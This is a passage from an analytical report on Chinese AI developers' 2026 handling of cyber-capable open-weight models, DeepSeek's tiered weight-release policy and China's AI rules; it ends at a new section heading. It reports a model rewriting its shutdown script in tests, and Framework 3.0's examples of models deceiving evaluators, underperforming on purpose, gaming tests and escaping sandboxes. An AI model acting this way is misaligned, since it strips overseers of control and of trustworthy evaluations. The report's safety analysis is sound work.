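It's also unclear whether the lag will stay this short. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI warned that its estimate does not predict when open models will follow. K3 came out three months later and was still far behind the leading US models.

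The lag between closed and open-weight models matters because it gives defenders time. Until an open-weight model matches the hacking skill of the closed ones, companies can use the closed ones to find and fix their own weaknesses, and the developers can watch for customers who misuse the models.

Price also matters, perhaps as much as skill. At the developers' advertised prices, one run through the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. A mediocre model at that price may be more useful than an excellent one for attacking hundreds of poorly defended organisations.

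### Three companies change course

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. The Next Web reported that K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November as planned.

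Tencent released Hy4 the same day, at first without its weights. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, by Sunil and Baptista in The Straits Times, reports that the company limited the model's security training to defensive work, such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. Tencent filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses). Its own specialists then tested Hy4 and found no sign of higher risk in cyberattacks, nor any meaningful help with harmful biological experiments. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, together with a report on the safety tests.

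Moonshot's claim is easier to evaluate than Tencent's because Moonshot specifies a point of comparison. Tencent found no "higher" risk, which could mean no higher than with its previous model, other open models or a search engine, and these are very different standards.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and offers it only as a hosted model. It introduced upgraded security measures alongside the model, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Journalists Ding and Anderson include Alibaba among the Chinese developers whose recent models have reduced offensive abilities. But TecAdmin noted that Alibaba had published neither a technical report nor a detailed model card at launch. Outsiders therefore could not tell what Alibaba had changed or with what effect.

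### How data filtering works

A large language model learns in stages. In pre-training, it is trained on an enormous amount of text. Many developers follow this with mid-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, often heavy on code and mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in practice environments, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. A developer can filter the data at any stage, usually with a program that scans the documents and practice tasks and discards those on a forbidden subject.

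Moonshot found that security content and vulnerability-research tasks had unintentionally entered its mid-training text and practice environments, and removed them from both, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The article doesn't mention filtering the pre-training text, which for most models includes much public writing about security. If Moonshot left that text alone, K3.1 Pro was probably trained on plenty of text about hacking but given much less practice at it.

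Filtering suits open-weight models better than refusal training does, because a model that has been filtered still has less hacking skill after someone downloads it and trains away its refusals. To restore the missing skill, that person would have to collect the material, build practice environments and pay to train a model of around three trillion parameters. Few lone hackers could afford that. A state-backed espionage group might, but it would probably find it simpler to use another model.

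Hacking is harder to filter out than biology, mainly because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Finding a memory error to fix it involves most of the same work as finding one to exploit it. A developer that removed everything relevant to hacking would have to remove much of what makes the model good at code, and coding is what many customers pay for. Dangerous biological knowledge is more specialised. Much of it is in a technical literature that a developer can remove without making the model worse at accounting or software, and OpenAI filtered some of that material out of gpt-oss.

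Feedback also comes faster in hacking than in biology. A model that tries an attack on a test machine learns within seconds whether it worked and can try again thousands of times, so it can work out by trial and error some of what nobody taught it. A biology experiment takes days or weeks and needs a laboratory, so a model without access to one depends much more on what it has read.

Filtering biology isn't simple either, because people developing vaccines need many of the same papers as people who intend harm. According to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*, Tencent says that Hy4 has extensive biology knowledge but is weaker than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments. Such a model may still explain a published method well.

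Filtering also removes skills that defenders need from models. Security teams use penetration testing to find holes in their own systems and reverse engineering to study malicious software, and Tencent removed training material on both. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations secure old software that receives little attention. The Decoder gives an example from July, when Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's models.

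Anthropic can avoid some of this trade-off because it keeps control of its models. It offers Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work. A company that publishes weights can't choose who gets them, so any weakening of the model affects every user. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect", and that no current method removes all of a model's risk.

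### How much of a reduction is 81%?

Moonshot's filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% in the unfiltered version to 19% in the released version. This cut the odds of success by more than half, from about 9.5 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1. The score fell by 9.5 percentage points, or about a tenth, but that understates the effect because the unfiltered version's score was already near the maximum.

The improvement over the predecessor was much larger. A model that scores 33% succeeds about once for every two failures, so K3.1 Pro's odds of success were nearly nine times higher even after filtering. CAISI rates models on a scale where 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds. On that scale, Moonshot's scores imply that the unfiltered version gained about 515 points over the predecessor and that the filter removed about 140 of them. The released model therefore kept roughly three quarters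 of the improvement.

So K3.1 Pro is less capable at hacking than it could have been, but far more capable than the model that had worried people in July. This is fairly good evidence that hacking skills are hard to filter out. Moonshot removed the security material from two stages of training, and the score still rose from 33% to 81%, probably in large part because the model had become a better programmer.

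The overall score doesn't show which tasks the filtered model could no longer do. If it failed mostly on the hardest ones, the filter may have prevented more harm than the score reflects. The 81% can't be compared with the 76.2% that the leading US models scored on ExploitBench, because Moonshot used a different test. The two tests may differ in difficulty even though the predecessor's 33% is close to K3's 32.2% on ExploitBench.

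Moonshot's stated aim is also modest. It said it did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, this permits any model that is weaker at hacking than the best existing model, open or closed, and K3 would have easily met that standard. The standard also loosens whenever OpenAI or Anthropic builds a model that is better at hacking, so it allows the abilities of downloadable models to keep rising a few months behind. Moonshot may have meant something stricter, but it would have to specify a level of ability to make that clear.

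### Misuse, draft rules and revenue

Moonshot and Tencent gave safety as their reason. Ding and Anderson link the changes to a government proposal to restrict exports of AI technology with hacking uses. Revenue may also be a motive, at least for Alibaba, because customers have to pay for a hosted model but can run a downloaded one themselves. The three explanations could all be true, but the dates fit some better than others.

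The best-known case of misuse came to light on 29 October, too late to have influenced Moonshot, which had already announced K3.1 Pro. That day the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The attacks began on 17 October and covered 11 days. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company said that the group had probably broken into about 140 of its targets, but confirmed further activity inside the network at only nine. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reported that the agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

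But there had been earlier warnings. In August, researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, said that Chinese state-affiliated hacking groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing work to AI, and that they preferred DeepSeek. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reported that the researchers had recorded no incident involving K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Moonshot could easily have concluded that hackers would use its models too once they became cheaper to run. It had also seen two governments publish a report on K3's hacking skills.

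However, filtering the most expensive Chinese models does little to stop attackers who prefer a cheap model from another company. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, the software that Vapor Panda had used to direct its agents. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap and capable enough and showed no visible guardrails when a user described the work as penetration testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

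It is also unclear whether Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's API, where the company could have cut the group off, or ran its own copy. Amazon found that attackers in another ARTEX campaign stole customers' access keys for AI models and used them to pay for their own agents, so at least some of these attackers rely on hosted access. Keeping weights private doesn't prevent that kind of misuse unless the company also monitors its customers.

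China's Ministry of Commerce published the draft export rules on 16 October, about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. Moonshot almost certainly decided on the filter before the draft appeared, because a week is too short to filter the data, repeat mid-training and reinforcement learning on a model of this size, and test the result against an unfiltered version. Officials may have told the company what was coming, or it may have guessed, but there is no public evidence of either. Z.ai also acted before the draft, reviewing the security risks of GLM-5.3 and alerting organisations to flaws in their systems before it released the weights in August.

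Tencent had 19 days between the draft and its launch, probably still too little time to act on the draft. Its choices don't follow the draft closely either. The ministry proposed restricting AI tools that discover vulnerabilities, but Tencent deliberately kept Hy4's training in finding software flaws. Tencent also had a more immediate reason to be careful. In October it had disclosed that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had searched for information on an Alibaba mapping service, which Tencent had not intended.

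Revenue explains little about the filtering. Moonshot gave away K3.1 Pro's weights, and the model is now less useful to customers who want security work done. Giving weights away had not obviously hurt Moonshot's sales before. Three days after unveiling K3, it had to stop accepting new subscriptions for lack of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. By August, after the weights had come out, it had more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Moonshot may list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, and a company preparing to list would not want an FBI warning to name its model as the one hackers prefer. This is a commercial motive for safety, though there is no direct evidence that it played a part.

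Alibaba's decision fits the revenue explanation much better, because the company had kept its largest models closed before either the draft rules or the CrowdStrike report existed. Qwen3-Max was available only through Alibaba's own services in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. Withholding weights requires no retraining, so Alibaba could have decided as late as launch day, a month after the draft rules and two weeks after the CrowdStrike report. But even when it opened Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, it reserved some features for paying customers. The open version handled only text and lacked the full million-token context window (the amount of material a model can work with at once), while the hosted version also accepted images and video, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported.

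With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba therefore returned to its usual practice. The draft rules may still have made that choice easier, since they could restrict the overseas deployment of models that the government considers "world-leading", and Alibaba can't withdraw weights that are already abroad. If security was an important reason for the choice, Alibaba should at least test the smaller Qwen4 models for hacking skills before releasing their weights, and publish the results.

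## DeepSeek's conditions for releasing model weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a general policy on what it must do before releasing the weights of any future model, whereas Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each made a decision about one model. Under this policy DeepSeek may keep the weights of its strongest models private and offer only hosted access.

### Releases before the policy

DeepSeek became famous with R1, which it released in January 2025 under the MIT licence. Inc. Russia (2026) notes that cloud companies could sell access to R1 without involving DeepSeek. DeepSeek had signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments a month before the release. Singer recalls that an earlier, weaker DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine.

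In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, again with open weights, and said it was only slightly behind the best American models. Shakeel Hashim pointed out in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that the model's system card did not mention any safety tests before release. Hashim allowed that DeepSeek might have tested the model without publishing the results, and thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. But some later model will be, and a developer that doesn't test won't find out until after the release.

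That is plausible, because DeepSeek had done something similar before. In September 2025 Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The evaluation's scope is unknown, and it came too early to cover the finished V3.2. Experts cited by Digitimes attributed the secrecy to the Chinese authorities' vigilance about AI risks, which they said leads companies to keep quiet to avoid damaging market confidence.

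A year later DeepSeek said more, though only in general terms. It said it ran safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. It also advised people who use its models as agents to restrict the agents' permissions and have a human approve important actions. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called agents' behaviour "untrustworthy", The Korea Times reported in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

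In November 2026 DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to evaluate V4 Pro, and Concordia published its report on the weekend of 28 and 29 November. DeepSeek had agreed not to alter or veto the findings, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). Concordia found the August version of the model substantially safer than the April one, with only a "limited capacity" to copy itself or deceive its developers. In some tests, however, the model resisted being shut down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that it tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

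If Concordia wants more work from DeepSeek, it has a reason to judge the company leniently, because DeepSeek can hire another evaluator next time. The promise not to veto the findings doesn't remove that pressure. But the report contains an unflattering result, which is some evidence that Concordia didn't simply write what DeepSeek wanted. Other Chinese developers have also used outside evaluators. Tencent had Hy4 reviewed by Fangcun AI and by Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, and Z.ai worked with Concordia in September, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*.

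Models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which is a harder problem for all such tests. In the same week, Fudan University researchers reported that several leading models, including DeepSeek's and Meta's, could recognise safety tests.

### The policy of 3 December

DeepSeek published the policy as a 12-page summary in the Transparency Center on its website. It names four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control means humans can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model, and it includes models that copy or improve themselves.

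DeepSeek considers a model's risk to depend on its abilities, its tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the fullest press account of the policy. A model that can deceive people, for example, may not be inclined to do so.

The tiers themselves depend on ability. DeepSeek compares each new model with two reference points, the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models, and it does this separately in each of the four areas. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore still land in the top tier for, say, biology. The rules for each tier, combined from 刘's article, ChinaTechNews and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, are:

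| Tier in a given risk area | Before any release | Before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1: below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment | Tests without filters |
| L2: at or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, approval | Tests without filters, a possible phased release, approval by the ethics committee |
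| L3: at or above the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis | Tests without filters, a sufficient safety margin recorded in writing, approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek's protective measures. If DeepSeek can't show a large enough margin for an L3 model, it can delay the release, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

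DeepSeek needs separate approvals to offer a model on its website or through its API and to publish the model's weights, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). DeepSeek can therefore accept a risk in a hosted model, which stays under its control, that it would not accept in a model that others can download.

The ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that they come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee can invite outside experts when needed. DeepSeek also promises to keep the staff who evaluate safety organisationally independent of those who manage releases. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the company will review the policy at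 least once a year.

### What the tests without filters would catch

The most useful new rule may be that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to release openly in all four areas with the filters on its servers switched off. (IT之家 mentions these tests only for L2, but 刘 and ChinaTechNews say they apply to all open releases.) Testing with the filters on would make the downloadable model look safer than it is. In Concordia's shutdown test, the difference was more than threefold.

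Switching off the filters leaves the refusal training in place, so a dangerous-capability test can score low because the model refused, even if someone who removed the refusals could get much more out of it. OpenAI addressed this before releasing gpt-oss by training the model to comply and then measuring what it could do. 刘, Exame and ChinaTechNews describe only the removal of service-level filters. If DeepSeek does nothing more, its results will show what a casual downloader could do with the model but may miss what a determined attacker could do after some fine-tuning.

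DeepSeek's refusals are also fairly weak. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores nine developers' models out of 100, with higher scores being better. On direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, DeepSeek scored 50.5 and Z.ai 95.3. On a benchmark that checks whether answers would practically help someone seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, DeepSeek scored 8.0, Z.ai 30.3 and Anthropic 77.0. Averaged over the two tests, only Mistral, a French developer, did worse than DeepSeek. These scores measure what models will answer, and a weak model that answers everything may do little harm. But they suggest that refusal training would provide less protection in DeepSeek's weights than in Z.ai's, even before anyone tampers with the models.

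### Kimi K3 in the tiers

Figures from the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 show how the system would work in practice. Suppose that DeepSeek had built K3 and applied its policy in July 2026. The strongest open-weight model at hacking was then GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models scored 76.2%. K3 scored between them, at 32.2%, so it would be in L2 for cyberattacks. The simulated network attack would also place K3 in L2, since K3 got further on average than GLM-5.2 but not nearly as far as the US models.

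DeepSeek would have had to analyse K3 against its red lines, mitigate the risk, test the model without filters, consider a phased release and get the committee's approval. It would also have had to assign K3 a level in each of the other three areas, which the assessment did not cover. An L3 result in biology, for instance, would have triggered the strictest rule regardless of K3's cyber scores.

Now suppose DeepSeek finished an identical model in December. By then Moonshot had released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which was far better at hacking than its predecessor even after the filtering. K3's abilities were therefore well below those of the best open-weight model, so the December copy would be in L1 and need only the standard assessment and the tests without filters. Unlike the July model, it would not need the red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although it would be just as good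 at breaking into computers.

L2 is also very wide. Under the July figures, a model that scored 25% on ExploitBench and one that scored 75% would be in the same tier, and DeepSeek could release either without demonstrating the safety margin required in L3. The red-line analysis might still block the release of the stronger model, but that would depend on the committee's judgement.

DeepSeek has probably never built a model that would have been in L3 for hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, but about eight months behind the leading US models overall. UK AISI's comparison on short hacking tasks gave a lag of five months. The headlines about DeepSeek withholding its best models therefore concern a tier that its models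 have probably not reached, at least for hacking.

A model's tier also depends on which tests DeepSeek picks. CAISI noted that V4 looked competitive with leading US models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, but did worse on some others, including the cyber benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond. Although high scores help DeepSeek sell a model, low scores are more convenient when assigning a tier because they mean fewer conditions. CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw any results, and DeepSeek could easily do the same.

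The upper boundary also depends on whether DeepSeek tests its competitors' models with safeguards on or off. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off, but an ordinary API customer has to test them with the filters on. Testing with filters on would make competitors look less capable at hacking than they are, and more of DeepSeek's own models would land in L3. It is unclear which measurement DeepSeek would use. For a model somewhat better than K3, the choice could determine whether DeepSeek has to prove a safety margin before releasing the weights.

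### Relative tiers and fixed thresholds

American developers mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do, regardless of what other models can do. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes an example from the first version of Google's framework, published in May 2024. A model reached the first level for autonomy if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and maintain more copies of itself. A Google model that could do this would have reached the level even if competitors had already released models that could do the same.

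The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' frameworks differ in how they define tiers and thresholds, how often they require tests, and how large a buffer they leave between test results and thresholds. Some provide for deleting a dangerous model's weights, and others only for pausing development. So there is no single American standard that DeepSeek has departed from.

The argument for a relative standard is based on marginal risk, the extra danger that one more release creates. If criminals can already download a model that is good at hacking, a slightly worse one adds little to what they can do. Withholding it would mostly hurt the hospitals and researchers who wanted to use it. A relative standard is also much easier to apply. DeepSeek can run the same benchmark on two models in a few days, but nobody has a good way to measure how much a model raises the chance of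 a biological attack.

But attackers don't always choose the most capable model, as the argument assumes they do. Those who used the ARTEX software, for example, mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. DeepSeek's tiers don't take price into account, and compared with the other open models available this autumn, the Flash models would probably be in L1 for cyberattacks, the tier with the fewest conditions.

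The other problem is that small increases in risk add up. Each developer can release a model a little stronger than the last and correctly say that it added only a little risk, but after several releases, downloadable models may have become far more dangerous. K3 came out about six weeks after GLM-5.2 and raised the highest open-weight score on ExploitBench by almost eight percentage points. Every such increase raises the L1 boundary for everyone who uses DeepSeek's rule.

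DeepSeek's red lines could stop this, because they are supposed to mark outcomes that are unacceptable regardless of what other companies have released. But a model in L1 doesn't need a red-line analysis. If another company published a model that crossed one of DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker model that also crossed it, as long as that model passed the standard assessment. Requiring the analysis for any model that reaches a fixed level of ability, whatever its tier, would close the gap.

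OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements in response to a competitor's release, but OpenAI would have to invoke that exception. Under DeepSeek's policy, the conditions loosen automatically whenever someone releases a better open model.

The upper boundary is relative to the leading developers' models, so the standard becomes more lenient when they advance quickly and stricter when they slow down. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped releasing stronger models, the bar for L3 would stay where it was while DeepSeek caught up, and DeepSeek would face its strictest rule sooner.

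### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek must record the safety margin of an L3 model in writing, but only internally. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. Outsiders therefore won't be able to tell whether a "sufficient" margin was large, or whether DeepSeek would have called the same margin insufficient for a model that mattered less to its business.

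DeepSeek's future model cards are to state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to release the model. This would be a clear improvement on V3.2. Its value will depend on whether DeepSeek includes test results, because a statement that it assessed the risks and found them acceptable wouldn't even count as a disclosure under SemiAnalysis's rules.

The committee can't provide much outside scrutiny either. All its regular members come from DeepSeek's teams, including the product team, whose work depends on releases. Outside experts attend only when DeepSeek thinks it needs them. 刘 doubts that any AI company will keep its safety promises when they conflict with its commercial interests.

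DeepSeek's commercial interests could favor either releasing or withholding weights. Open weights made the company famous, and if it withheld them, customers who must keep their data in-house could switch to other Chinese open models. But customers who stayed would have to buy hosted access from DeepSeek, as Inc. Russia points out. DeepSeek could therefore withhold weights out of concern for safety or to raise revenue, and without the analysis, outsiders would have to guess which.

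DeepSeek hasn't withheld any model under the policy, which was only two days old on 5 December. The first real test may be V4.1-Pro, the larger model DeepSeek announced in September. If it beats K3.1 Pro in any of the four areas, it will be at least in L2, and its model card should explain why the committee approved the release. The leading American developers have already accepted some delay. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, 刘 reports.

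### Where the norms came from

DeepSeek's four areas match the four in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with EU law, though the code's chemical and biological category also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* describes the code's definition of loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. DeepSeek's definition is almost identical.

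ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute. These categories cover cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek could have taken the areas in its policy from this Chinese framework, so their presence doesn't show that it wrote the policy for European regulators.

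The framework's first version came out in July 2025 as a template for developers to adopt. It has red lines and "yellow lines", which give early warning, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to get and spread, and the framework lists benchmarks for checking how close a model comes to it.

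DeepSeek adopted the original framework's idea of red lines but sorts models differently. Under the original framework, a model's category depends on how close it comes to the red lines, an approach more like the fixed thresholds in American frameworks. DeepSeek first compares the model with its competitors and analyses the red lines only for L2 and L3 models.

In November 2026 Concordia and Z.ai published a companion for open weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the triggers for action before release must be more cautious for open weights, since the developer can't restrict or monitor the model afterwards. How much more cautious depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could cope. Only the third factor concerns the model's capabilities. The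 others could catch a cheap model that many hackers are likely to use, which DeepSeek's tiers would miss.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their open-weight framework because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Concordia's own shutdown test, published the same month, may be the first such evidence. The model resisted shutdown more often without filters, and people who download the weights wouldn't have those filters. DeepSeek includes loss of control in its tests without filters, which looks like the safer choice.

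The two documents also make a very similar case for openness. Tse and colleagues say that open weights speed up academic research, drive economic innovation, increase transparency and add to society's defences. DeepSeek lists the same benefits in the same order. Concordia had just finished its paid evaluation of V4 Pro, so the two organisations were in contact, but it isn't known whether Concordia helped to draft the policy.

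DeepSeek says it aims to manage the risks while preserving the value of open weights. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026), the company says it bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Actualno attributes the policy directly to growing concern among Chinese researchers and regulators about agents that could escape human control. The timing is consistent with that account, but DeepSeek does not mention a government order in its explanation.

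## What Chinese rules require developers to test and report

China has more binding rules on AI than the United States, but they apply mainly to services for the public in mainland China and mostly concern the content those services produce. No Chinese law required DeepSeek to write its release policy. Recent official documents discuss models that deceive testers or resist shutdown, but these documents are guidance that developers are not legally required to follow.

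### Registration, content tests and labels

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. It applies to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the mainland public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include every large chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes how Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while CAC finished the rules.

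In 2024, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out the tests for registration. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion and discrimination to leaked trade secrets and unreliable medical advice. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions sampled from a set it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those sampled from a set it should answer. The tests do not cover whether a model can break into a company network.

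Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. A National Data Administration draft from late November 2026 would go further and ban AI companies from generating material that endangers national security or conflicts with mainstream values, according to the Hong Kong news service 經濟通. Under the draft, a company that had taken reasonable precautions could face less liability.

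These rules probably don't apply to weights that a company posts abroad. The Interim Measures exempt anyone who develops generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, and mainland users can't normally access Hugging Face, where most of the weights are posted. A company that uses DeepSeek's weights to run a public chatbot in Shanghai is subject to CAC's requirements, but a company that does so in São Paulo is not.

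The content rules still affect the weights that users download abroad. DeepSeek and Alibaba also offer their models in China, so they train them to pass the Chinese tests, and the downloaded weights reflect that training. A user abroad may therefore get a model that avoids certain political subjects, but no assurance about its hacking skills. The Ministry of Commerce's draft export list would restrict sending some weights abroad, but it isn't in force.

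### What Framework 3.0 says about deception and shutdown

On 14 September 2026 TC260 issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a new version of its main guidance on AI risks, prepared under CAC's direction, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. The framework lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" among the risks built into models. To finish a task, a model may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

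A separate box gives examples from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to stop. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models have also exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped its isolation and broken into real systems outside. TC260 concludes that such behaviour could make safety tests less reliable and human intervention less effective.

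The first version, from 2024, said that nobody could rule out a future loss of control. The second, from 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in that version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's constant attention to information content. Version 3.0 says that much of this behaviour has already happened.

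TC260 also acknowledges that open models' safeguards are easy to remove and hard to repair. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards.

None of this creates a legal duty. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework isn't mandatory but is a benchmark regulators may follow. In a fuller Chinese version of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen calls it a ruler regulators can use to measure companies. A company that wants to stay on good terms with CAC has a reason to comply, but no published rule specifies which test result would oblige it to hold a model back.

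TC260's risk grades would also be hard to apply to models that anyone can download. The grades depend on where people use the AI, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The same model might get a low grade as a coding assistant in a small firm and a high one in a power grid. When Z.ai posts weights, it knows roughly how capable the model is but not where people will use it. American frameworks avoid this problem because their thresholds are based on capability.

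Much of the practical advice is for organisations that run agents. The Korean news site OhmyNews compares the appendix on agents to personnel management. An organisation gives each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, has a human approve risky actions, and cancels the agent's credentials when it is retired. These measures are sensible for a bank that runs agents, but they do little about someone who downloads a model to attack the bank.

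Some of this may become binding under rules that are still being planned. The Standard reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up work on a general AI law, according to IT之家. It repeated the promise on 3 November and said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, 凤凰网 reported.

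### Who hears about incidents and vulnerabilities

China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures took effect in November 2025. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), points out that they require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Ordinary network operators have four hours to report them.

The measures grade incidents by damage, such as money lost or personal records leaked, not by what a model did. If an agent crashes a few of its developer's own servers during training, the damage may be too small to count, even if the way it happened would alarm a safety researcher. An agent that broke into another company and stole a million customer records would more clearly count.

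Separate rules from 2021 cover vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that attackers can exploit. Anyone who finds one must normally not publish the details until the software's maker offers a fix. Publishing earlier requires an assessment by the industry and public security ministries. The finder may tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product, but may not share an unpublished flaw with any other foreign organisation. A Chinese company must report flaws in its own products to the industry ministry within two days.

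Security researchers elsewhere also usually wait for a fix before publishing a flaw, because early publication helps attackers. But in China, government ministries decide on exceptions and hear about flaws in Chinese products before the public does.

### The review and release of GLM-5.3

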